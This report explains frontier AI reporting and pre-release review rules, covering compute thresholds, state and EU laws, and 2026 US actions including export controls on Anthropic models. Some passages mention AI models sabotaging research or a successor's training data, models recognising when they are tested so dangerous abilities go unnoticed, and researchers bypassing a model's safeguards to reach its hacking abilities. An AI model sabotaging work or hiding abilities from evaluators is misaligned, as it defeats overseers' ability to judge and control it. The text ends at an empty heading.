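# Mandatory Reporting and Government Safety Review of Frontier AI

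## What can a government require of an AI developer?

Until recently, the few companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence models decided alone how to test them, what to disclose and when to release them. Governments now want a part in those decisions. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the largest models to assess their risks and report serious incidents. California's governor signed a reporting law in September 2025, and New York's governor signed another that December. The US federal government has no comparable law, but in June 2026 it set up a voluntary scheme under which companies give officials access to models before release.

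These schemes combine reporting and review. In reporting, the developer gives the government information such as that a model exists, how it performed in tests, and what has gone wrong with it. In a review, officials or outside experts examine the model or the company directly. Nobody proposes to apply these requirements to all software that uses AI, so each scheme must first define which models it covers.

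### Which models count

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. "General-purpose" means that it can do many kinds of work, such as writing, programming and research. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as frontier if its performance on a broad set of standard tests is no more than a year behind the state of the art.

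That definition works well enough for researchers but is awkward for legislators, because a developer needs to know whether a law applies before there is a finished model to test, and because a model's standing can change when rivals release new models. Most laws therefore use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A compute threshold is the number of operations above which a legal duty applies. The EU's threshold is 10^25 operations, and California's, which other US states have borrowed, is 10^26.

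*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission, gives four reasons for basing the threshold on training compute. Models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable, in a fairly predictable way. Developers can estimate how much compute they will use before training starts. Outsiders, such as the cloud company that rents out the chips, can check the amount without seeing trade secrets. And since compute costs money, a high threshold puts the burden on companies that can afford it.

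The arithmetic is simple. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) include a common rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the fragments of words it learns from. The six comes from the work done per parameter for each token: about two operations to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to correct the parameters afterwards. Take a model with one trillion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

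6 × 10^12 × (1.5 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^25 operations

The model's training compute is nine times the EU's threshold and just under the American one. Training on another 1.7 trillion tokens would put it over the American threshold. The rule for estimating compute applies to "dense" models, which use all their parameters on every token. Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, and for those the calculation counts only that fraction.

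A developer can also calculate training compute from its hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. With the chip speed and 50% utilisation that the Commission assumes in one of its examples, 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips would need about 105 days for this training run. Neither method is exact, and the Commission accepts estimates within a 30% margin, which here means anything from 6.3 × 10^25 to 1.17 × 10^26. That whole range lies above the European threshold, but an American developer with the same uncertainty could not be sure whether its model exceeded the American threshold.

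### What the measure misses

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes training compute as "only a very imperfect proxy for risk", useful for choosing which models deserve a closer look but not for deciding whether a model is safe enough. Compute also misses some models that deserve a closer look, and this problem has grown.

One problem with compute thresholds is that they count all training operations alike, although those late in training now add more capability. Developers first pretrain a model to predict text, then train it further, for instance by reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and the training process rewards success. California's total includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, as Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains, and so does the EU's. *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than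 GPT-4.5* (2025), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that newer methods let a developer cut pretraining compute roughly tenfold and get the same performance. That saving is as large as the gap between the European and American thresholds. OpenAI's GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5 and still beat it at coding and search, though Epoch AI expected the dip in training compute to be temporary.

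Neither threshold counts compute spent when the model runs. A model can often do better by reasoning longer, or by trying a problem many times and keeping the best answer. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives an example in which a capability that would take 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 in a model that works this way. These figures are not measured, but if they are even roughly right, such a model would fall below both thresholds.

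In distillation, a smaller model learns from a larger one. The EU's guidelines let the developer leave the larger model's training compute out of the smaller model's total.

Training also keeps getting more efficient. After the Chinese company DeepSeek produced a strong model comparatively cheaply, a Commission spokesperson conceded to the legal news service Out-Law that developers could reach frontier capabilities with less compute.

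At the same time, a fixed threshold covers more models every year because companies keep building bigger ones. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2027 and over 200 by 2030. This growth is a reason to raise the threshold, even though efficiency is a reason to lower it. Erben and colleagues favored raising the EU's threshold to 10^26 so that regulators would have a manageable number of models to examine. In April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to any update, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test for EU's AI Act* (2026).

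European regulators can designate a model for regulation even if it falls below the compute threshold. California's SB 53 (2025) provides no comparably quick option. In the bill's findings, the legislature acknowledged that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks, but it left the matter to future legislation. Erben and colleagues still consider training compute the best measure available before a model is deployed. The alternatives they examined meet regulators' needs less well, especially the need for a figure that is available before the model is built.

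### From publishing a document to stopping a model

Three public bodies come up constantly in this field:

- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small division of the US Commerce Department, tests frontier models under agreements with their developers. In November 2026 PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) gave its name as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.
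- The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also tests models but is not a regulator. Brundage and colleagues put it at over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, well ahead of its American counterpart.
- The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act. The Commission's power to fine their developers began on 2 August 2026.

Some of the measures governments ask for are much more demanding than others. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine laws, bills and voluntary codes, and finds the less demanding duties in nearly all of them and the more demanding ones in few. Kodama and Chen (2026), in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, set out the Californian and European duties for the staff who have to comply with them. The table lists the measures from least to most demanding.

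| Measure | What it involves | Illustration | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing a safety framework | The developer writes down how it assesses and limits severe risks | California requires large frontier developers to put theirs on their websites | Kodama and Chen |
| Reporting a model and its test results | The developer tells the government that the model exists and what its assessments found | EU law gives developers two weeks to notify the Commission once they know a model will cross the threshold | Erben and colleagues |
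| Reporting incidents | The developer tells the government when something has gone wrong | California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger | Kodama and Chen |
| External audit | An outside body checks the developer's safety claims or practices | Illinois's S.B. 315 makes third-party evaluation compulsory | CSIS |
| Pre-release review | The government, or someone acting for it, examines a model before the public can use it | Five companies, among them OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have testing agreements with CAISI | CSIS |
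| Licensing | The developer may not release a model, or even build it, without permission | OpenAI itself called for licences for powerful models in 2023 | CSIS |
| Power to stop a model | The government can block access to a model or have it shut down | On June 12, 2026 a US export-control directive barred non-US citizens from two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable | CSIS |

Licensing is the big step up in this table because it requires a company to get government approval before releasing a model. A company can publish its framework, report its incidents, undergo an audit and give government testers access to its model, and still release the model on the day it planned. In practice the distinction is less clear, since officials who can prolong a review, or follow it with an order, have some of the same power over a release.

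The word "audit" is also ambiguous. Many laws and bills refer to third-party evaluation, which can mean only that outside experts test a model. Brundage and colleagues call for more than this. They want auditors with secure access to confidential information to check the company's claims and examine how it makes safety decisions, protects its models from theft and uses them internally. Developers have resisted even third-party evaluation. According to CSIS, the bills that became California's and New York's laws both included compulsory outside evaluation at some stage, but legislators removed it from the final versions.

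The strictest measures have had less success in the states. California's S.B. 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, a provision that both critics and supporters called the "kill switch". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, and none of the newer bills that CSIS examined in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York included this requirement.

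### What "mandatory" can mean

A government can make any of these measures strongly or weakly binding. The clearest binding requirement is a statute with penalties. Under SB 53, as Kodama and Chen explain, a large developer faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish its framework, fails to report an incident, or breaks its own framework. Because the company writes the framework that the state enforces, a cautious legal department has a reason to promise little. The fines are also small for these firms. The law defines a large developer as one with annual revenue above $500 million, so a single maximum fine is less than 0.2% of annual revenue.

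A president, minister or agency can also tell developers what to do. If no statute authorizes the demand, a company that refuses breaks no law, though it may lose contracts or goodwill. Such demands are quick to make, but even a formal order may not outlast the government that issued it. President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 set reporting requirements for models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and Ansari now lists it as revoked. Other executive acts are binding because they rest on an older law. The June 12 directive against Anthropic's models relied on export controls, which carry their own penalties but which Congress did not write with AI safety reviews in mind.

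Other schemes are voluntary, though a company that declines to take part runs some risk. One is the federal framework for testing models' hacking abilities. The White House finalised it in August 2026 (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, 2026) but had still not published the text a month later (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden as concerns about threats mount*, 2026). A developer deciding whether to take part will remember that the same government cut off many of a competitor's users in June, whether or not officials meant that as a warning.

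The EU's Code of Practice, a detailed guide to complying with the AI Act, is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it. Companies that don't sign must show by other means that they meet the Act's requirements, and the Commission has told them to expect more requests for information and for access to their models.

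## Why require reports and reviews, and what speaks against them?

The case for compulsory reporting is that developers know things about their models that governments don't, including some that bear on public safety, and have reasons to keep them quiet. On this view, a government that wants to know has to require disclosure. Most of the disagreement is about whether a requirement is necessary and what its drawbacks would be.

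### What developers know and why they may not tell

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), an early and detailed case for reporting, starts from an "information deficit" between industry and government. A developer knows how it trained a model, what it plans to train next and what the model did in safety tests. Officials mostly know what the company publishes, whereas aviation regulators can inspect a new aircraft technology for themselves. As an example of the result, the paper cites early drafts of the EU's AI Act, which failed to address general-purpose models at all.

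Much of what developers know is commercial detail, but some of it concerns danger to the public. Kolt and colleagues want developers to report whether a model has found new software vulnerabilities, can copy itself, or gives people more help than existing tools in making a dangerous pathogen. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

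Kolt and colleagues give several reasons why a company might keep such findings to itself. A report can reveal trade secrets, damage the company's reputation or help people who are suing it. A company that reports alone also takes risks that its competitors avoid. This last reason is the best argument for making reports mandatory, because even a company that wants to report may hold back until it knows the others will report too.

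Voluntary disclosure has been patchy. Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that developers were inconsistent about whether and when they published model cards, which describe a new model and its testing, and about what they included in them. California's legislature reached the same view in SB 53, finding that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient". The finding is reproduced in *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), a dataset of compliance cases.

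Kolt and colleagues left open whether the law should compel reporting. In the voluntary version, companies would pay a deposit and get it back in stages as they kept their promises. In the regulatory version, the state would punish false reports. Either way, only the government would see how a company builds its models. Outside experts and other developers would see information about risks and safeguards, but a developer would receive its competitors' findings only if it shared its own.

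Since then, President Biden's executive order, which they hoped to build on, has been revoked, and California, New York and Illinois have chosen to regulate. Their laws send information to officials and the public but do not provide for the exchange of information between developers. Part of the industry now supports regulation too. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a blueprint that a frontier developer published in June 2026. The blueprint would write the state laws into federal law, strengthen CAISI and stop states from making their own rules. That limit on the states may be a large part of its appeal to developers.

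### Harm before release

Product safety rules usually apply when a company sells something, but an AI model can do damage earlier because its developer uses it internally first. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, from 24 February 2026, and the company announced the model on 7 April. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before its launch. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) gives both examples.

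In some ways a model is more dangerous before release than after. Staff may use versions without the usual safety filters. The model may have access to the company's code, its training systems and even its own weights, the files that hold its parameters. Few or no outsiders are testing it. Delaney and colleagues worry about models misbehaving on their own initiative and about employees misusing them. Either could lead to stolen weights, a large cyberattack or sabotage of the company's research. Sabotage becomes more serious as companies use models to build the next ones, since a model could corrupt its successor's training data. A company may also prefer never to sell a model that greatly speeds up research, and a rule that applies at release would then never cover it.

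A regulator cannot ask about a system it doesn't know exists (Kwon and Casper, 2026, *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*), so the company has to disclose it. New York requires large developers to file a disclosure statement before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state. New York and California also require summaries of the risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

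Quarterly reporting is too slow for some models. Mythos Preview went from first internal use to public announcement in six weeks, which could fall entirely between two reports. Delaney and colleagues would have developers write a new report whenever they start using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. They also note that neither state sets a minimum standard for how a company must manage these risks. In July 2025 the Carnegie Endowment found that no major developer was publishing risk assessments of its internal models, but by February 2026 Anthropic had published a risk report that Delaney and colleagues could draw on for their template.

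### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" about when governments should act. Models improve quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Governments that act early may lock in ineffective rules, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to serious harm.

Both dangers are real. The first has already appeared in compute thresholds, which more efficient training has weakened. The United States has usually taken the second risk by waiting. Mark and Scher (2025) note in *Governing AI R&D* that it created the Federal Aviation Administration after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956, and reformed financial regulation only after the 2008 crisis. They doubt that society could recover in the same way from a system more intelligent than people.

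Supporters of reporting see it as a way to act early without guessing. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study of SB 53, Ziosi, Singer and colleagues (2026) argue that the state should let companies design their own safety practices, because companies have most of the expertise. The companies would disclose what they do and their evidence that it works. Officials would check the claims, and legislators would use what they learn to write better rules later. If the fears turn out to be exaggerated, some rich companies will have done unnecessary paperwork. The name "trust but verify" comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which first set out the approach. It also has support among free-market conservatives. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes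 faster than detailed rules can.

So far, reporting requirements rely more on trust than on verification. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), SB 53 gives the state no systematic way to check compliance, so it must rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Ziosi and colleagues call the law "a critical first step" but want better outside evaluation and fuller information on serious incidents. Even an honest report can be wrong. Bengio and colleagues warn that models now more often recognise when someone is testing them, so a developer may miss a dangerous ability.

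### Cost and smaller firms

The best official estimate of the work that reporting takes comes from a rule the Commerce Department proposed under Biden, which called for quarterly reports on advanced models and computing clusters. The department expected reporting to take 5,000 hours a year across at most 15 companies, or about 333 hours each, which is roughly two months' work for one employee. Rinehart (2025) notes in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* that industry groups called the estimate far too low. The chief executive of a cryptocurrency payments firm put the cost at $570,000 to $815,500 per company per year. Rinehart also asked three chatbots to estimate the hours while playing compliance officers, and their answers ranged from 280 to 1,140 hours for the first year.

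Even $815,500 is only 0.16% of $500 million, the annual revenue above which California and New York count a frontier developer as large. Neither law targets small developers, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) shows. Rinehart also discusses costs in the billions, but those come from California privacy rules that could apply to as many as 52,326 businesses.

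This reply depends on the compute threshold. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) also argues that costs would be small and few companies would be affected, but it assumes that legislators will raise the threshold over time. If they don't, more and more companies will have to report. The estimates also leave out external audits and reviews that delay a release, which could cost a company far more than paperwork.

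A better version of the cost objection is that companies may have to satisfy many states at once. Frazier and Thierer, in *Blue States Plot to Defeat Trump's AI Policy Vision*, complain that California, Colorado, Illinois and New York are imposing their will on the whole country. For frontier reporting the problem is modest so far, since Delaney and colleagues describe the Californian and New York texts as substantially identical. In any case, the objection supports a single federal rule, which could require just as much reporting.

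### Trade secrets and dangerous findings

In a court filing quoted in Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*, Elon Musk's company xAI called another Californian law, AB 2013, a "trade secrets-destroying disclosure regime that hands competitors a roadmap". The law makes developers publish summaries of their training data. Detailed safety reports could also help people who want to do harm, for example by describing how a model helped design a pathogen or how a company guards its weights.

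The usual way to protect sensitive information in reports is to give different readers different versions. SB 53 lets a company redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security, according to Bloomberg Government's *What Businesses Need to Know About California’s AI Safety Law*. Delaney and colleagues want the section on insider threats to go to regulators in a confidential annex. The state then has to keep the material safe. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests that states exchange confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use.

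Letting companies redact their public reports while officials read the full version deals with most of the trade-secret objection. But the more a company redacts, the less the public can check and the more checking depends on those officials. The officials also learn things they could use to put pressure on a company they dislike.

### Compelled speech

In the United States, a law that makes a company publish something regulates its speech, and the First Amendment limits such laws. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, set out three tests that a court might apply:

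- Strict scrutiny: the law must be narrowly tailored to a compelling state interest. Laws rarely survive this.
- Intermediate scrutiny, for commercial speech: the law must directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary.
- *Zauderer* review, named after a 1985 case: the state may require "purely factual and uncontroversial" disclosures if they are reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome. Most laws survive this.

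xAI's challenge to AB 2013 is the first big test. In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law. The disclosures help customers compare AI models, he reasoned, so they are probably commercial speech. He then chose intermediate scrutiny over the easier *Zauderer* test, and found that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility" of winning but not a likelihood. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces much of the ruling. By June xAI's appeal was before the Ninth Circuit. On 18 November the company asked the court to reverse Bernal's refusal, and ten days later the court had not published a decision, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*.

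Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* explains that a broad ruling for xAI could also undermine the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois, though a lawyer on California's side told the publication that the state would probably win. Not all free-speech advocates side with xAI. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) summarises the institute's brief, which argued that the public needs more transparency about AI systems.

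A requirement to publish safety reports may be harder to defend in court than a requirement to summarise training data, because whether a model poses a catastrophic risk is a judgement, while where a dataset came from is a fact. The Ninth Circuit has blocked a Californian law that made online services report on the risks their products posed to children and what they were doing about them, because the law required businesses to "opine" on harmful content. California could answer that a safety framework concerns the company's own product and not what other people say online. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to require facts rather than judgements on contested questions. A law that followed this advice would require developers to report which tests they ran and what the results were, and would have a better chance in court than one that required them to say how dangerous they think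 their models are.

Licensing raises a different constitutional problem because the government would stop a release in advance. Mark and Scher think courts would probably allow it with proper procedural safeguards, but only if Congress passed a new law. They are less sure that an agency could write rules fast enough.

### China

Frazier and Thierer also argue that costly state rules will hobble America's effort to lead the world in AI. CSIS reports that the federal government has opposed state regulation partly because it fears that regulation will discourage development. This objection is stronger against reviews than against reports. A company can file reports while it trains its next model, and spending two months of one employee's time on them will not decide who leads. A review that delays a release by months might matter. Mark and Scher reply that controls on release would protect the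 American lead by keeping valuable technology from rivals. That may hold for a model whose weights anyone could download, but it is less convincing for one available only through the developer's own service.

Disclosure could also speed up the AI race by showing competitors how much a company gains from using AI in its own research. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) acknowledges this risk but calls it minimal compared with the benefits of outside oversight.

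Competition from China also makes the companies' motives harder to judge. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, observes that big American labs are warning of risk just as cheap, downloadable Chinese models reduce their commercial advantage. This is a good reason to examine which rules they favour. A licence requirement could keep cheaper competitors out of the market, but a duty to report incidents would do little to stop them selling.

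### Reading the reports, and reading silence

Reports are of little use to officials who cannot understand them. Kolt and colleagues say that a government recipient needs secure systems, technical competence, the authority to respond, and independence, and that governments must develop this new capacity. They suggest funding it in the law that creates the reporting duty, and sending reports on hacking or biology to agencies that already specialise in them. Britain's AISI shows that a government can hire many technical staff, but competition for them is strong. Since working on *Trust but Verify*, one of its writers has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI.

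If a state receives few incident reports, even a skilled reviewer has to work out why. The models may be safe, or companies may be hiding their failures or not looking for them. Kolt and colleagues accept that a duty to disclose test results may discourage some developers from testing rigorously. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, the Institute for Law & AI says there are already signs of underreporting under the EU's rules, which it attributes partly to doubt about what the duty to report covers.

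California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation. If officials would discover one in ten unreported incidents, the expected fine for not reporting an incident would be at most $100,000. The bad publicity from reporting it could easily cost a large company more.

Kolt and colleagues would change this calculation by penalizing companies for false reports, which independent auditors would help catch, and giving them some legal protection for what they report honestly. The protection needs limits, or a company could escape a deserved lawsuit by reporting the problem first. Kolt and colleagues would also have companies report near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but didn't. Silence would then be easier to interpret, because a large developer that reports no near misses in a year is probably not looking for them.

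## How did the United States come to review models before release?

An executive order of October 2023 first required AI developers to report to the federal government. President Donald Trump, who had campaigned against the order and promised to leave the industry alone, revoked it less than fifteen months later. In June 2026 his administration issued a directive that led Anthropic to withdraw its two most capable models, and then asked OpenAI to hold back one of its models.

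### Biden's reporting order

President Joe Biden based the reporting duty in Executive Order 14110 on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence and survey its capacity. Section 4.2, printed in the Federal Register (2023), told the Commerce Department to collect reports from any company that was developing a "dual-use foundation model", or that showed it intended to. The term meant a general-purpose model powerful enough to threaten national security. Companies had to report:

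- training runs under way or planned, and how they protected them from attack;
- who held the model's weights, and how securely;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm, and what the company had done in response.

Until NIST, the government's standards institute, wrote guidance on testing, the third item had to include any tests of whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon, find and exploit software flaws, manipulate events or copy itself.

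The order's provisional thresholds were 10^26 operations for most models and 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Owners of large computing clusters also had to report each cluster's location and computing power. This rule covered clusters with a theoretical peak of at least 10^20 operations per second, which takes about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. A developer using such a cluster would reach the 10^26 threshold in under 12 days at peak speed, or in about 23 days at a more realistic 50% utilisation. Officials could therefore learn that a company was able to train a reportable model before it started training one.

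Section 4.2 compelled companies to provide information but didn't give the government access to a model or let it delay a release. The requirement worked for a while. By September 2024, Commerce had collected a first round of answers from the main developers and cloud companies through a mandatory survey, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*.

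On September 11, 2024, the department proposed to turn this into a standing rule with quarterly reports. Covered companies with nothing to report would have to confirm that, according to AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). Failing to respond would therefore be a violation. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce agency that runs export controls, wrote the proposal as an amendment to its regulations on industrial surveys. Comments closed on October 11, according to Freshfields' *US Signals Expanded AI Export Regulations in Forthcoming Reporting Requirements* (2024). The agency did not finish the rule before Biden left office.

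Trump revoked Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, the first day of his second term, which ended the federal duty to report. Three days later he signed another order, reproduced by CounselStack, to remove earlier policies that "act as barriers to American AI innovation". States then began to write their own reporting requirements.

### The order of June 2, 2026

The administration changed course after April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and its hacking abilities. Officials drafted an order for the government to examine such models before release. Trump planned to sign it on May 21 in front of technology executives, but cancelled the signing. According to *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026), reporters had heard of calls from David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, and other industry figures. Trump said he cancelled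 because the United States led China in AI and nothing should get in the way of that, according to PBS News' *Trump signs executive order*.

The version Trump signed on June 2 cut the review from 90 days to 30. It is unclear how much else changed. Mitchell calls the May text broader, but *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, finds no other major difference between the signed order and a leaked draft.

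The White House's Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, is mostly about defending government computers. Section 3 deals with frontier models and works in three steps.

1. The government develops a classified set of tests for hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model", after consulting other officials.
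2. A developer can ask whether its model is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days.
3. The developer and the government together choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who get the model early so that they can fix their own weaknesses.

Trump gave the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days, until August 1, to design the review process. They only had to consult the Commerce Department, through NIST, even though NIST's CAISI was the body already testing frontier models.

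The 30 days run up to a model's release to trusted partners. As the law firm Fenwick points out in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, the public usually gets a model after the partners do, so the whole delay can be longer than 30 days.

Trump's order is narrower than Biden's. Its tests cover hacking, it doesn't mention biological weapons, and it requires no reports. But it goes further by giving officials access to the model itself before anyone can buy it, and a say in who the first customers are.

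Section 3 ends with a disclaimer that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The disclaimer limits only what officials can do under Section 3, and Section 5 preserves any authority that other laws already give an agency. Section 5 also creates no right that a company could enforce in court, so a developer that felt coerced could not sue to enforce the disclaimer.

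### Export controls on Fable and Mythos

Ten days later Commerce used one of those other laws. Anthropic had just released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, the version of Mythos open to the public. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an American company then told senior officials that researchers had found a way around the safeguards. Anyone who used it could access the hacking abilities the safeguards were meant to restrict, such as finding unknown software flaws and writing working attacks on them.

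On June 12 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs an export licence for something it could previously supply without one. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model, anywhere in the world, including its own foreign staff in the United States. The company could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

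The letter was poorly targeted. It did not cover an American criminal who knew the trick, but it did cover a Canadian engineer at Anthropic who might have helped to fix the problem. It stopped such a criminal only because Anthropic could not carry it out as written.

Lutnick relied on two provisions. One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other, in the export regulations, allows Commerce to demand a licence where an item might end up with the military intelligence services of countries such as China or Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the second concern had a factual basis, given what the models could reportedly do, but finds the rest of the legal case new in several ways:

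- Commerce had never treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology.
- It treated remote use of a model as an export. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, still on its website, it had taken the view that using software over the internet is not an export if no code or technology changes hands.
- It used a provision aimed at particular countries to cover every foreign person in the world.

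The Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress, would give Commerce power over remote access. Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that Congress thinks the department lacks that power now. Rep. Liccardo wrote to Lutnick within a week. *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) describes the directive as a significant new application of export law. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have the directive struck down.

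Commerce lifted the controls in two stages. On June 26 Lutnick allowed a list of trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees to use Mythos 5 without a licence. He had decided that "appropriate safeguards are in place" (quoted in Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*). Fable 5 stayed blocked. A letter of June 30 lifted the licence requirement for both models, as Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports, and Anthropic restored them on July 1. Because the controls lasted only 18 days, the customer's lawsuit may never produce a ruling on whether they were lawful.

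### The staged release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26. After it showed officials its plans and what the models could do, they asked it to begin with a small group of trusted partners. OpenAI agreed and gave the government the partners' names. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the change as "bad news" in a post quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. On July 8, 12 days after the limited launch, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad one.

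Officials did not publicly cite a law for this request, and Order 14409 could not serve as the legal basis because the framework it called for did not yet exist. OpenAI described the arrangement as a short-term step while the two sides worked out a repeatable process. It also said it did not believe that "this kind of government access process should become the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

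OpenAI could technically have refused. But the limited launch came exactly two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, and a company with a finished model had good reason to think Commerce could send another letter.

### The framework

The White House finished the framework by its August 1 deadline but did not publish it. On August 4 officials went over it with staff from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports some of what they heard. The framework covers closed models, whose weights the developer does not release, if they have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks, but it does not clearly define either condition. During the 30-day review the developer must keep the model in a high-security environment, limit its own employees' access and log who uses it. Officials from several parts of the administration take part in the review,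 and they encouraged companies to submit models that are nearly ready for release rather than early versions.

That last request limits what the review can do about internal deployment, which may by then have gone on for months.

Open models, whose weights anyone can download, are exempt. A check before release arguably matters most for these models, because nobody can recall the weights once people have downloaded them. Officials told the companies that they might include open models later, according to Mitchell (2026) in *SCOOP*.

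The people who defended the secrecy to Mitchell cited national security and said the document was still evolving. Order 14409 does require the tests to be classified, and it makes sense to hide the questions from the people who build the models, but the order does not require secrecy for the rest. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a free-market think tank, accepted that there might be good reasons to classify the tests but saw none "to hide how the program works". Stan (2026) points out in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that secrecy also gives big companies a commercial advantage, because they are the ones that have read the rules.

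Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7 and sued on September 1. Allen (2026) sets out the group's case in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. The government soon handed over 132 pages, which revealed very little, according to Marcus (2026) in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. The two sides then agreed on a narrower request, but the White House cyber office refused it entirely on October 30, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The framework was still unpublished by early November.

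The refusal came with an index of the 30 records withheld, and the index is informative in its own right. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes three kinds of record:

- The framework itself is a seven-page document dated July 31. The government considers that disclosing the withheld material could cause "grave damage to national security".
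- For the legal authority behind the framework, the government points to a draft executive order of May 24, three days after Trump cancelled the first signing. It withholds the draft as legal advice and internal deliberation.
- The other 28 records, nearly all of them emails, told AI companies which trusted partners the government had cleared to use a covered model before release. They run from June 25 to September 17.

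### Is this licensing?

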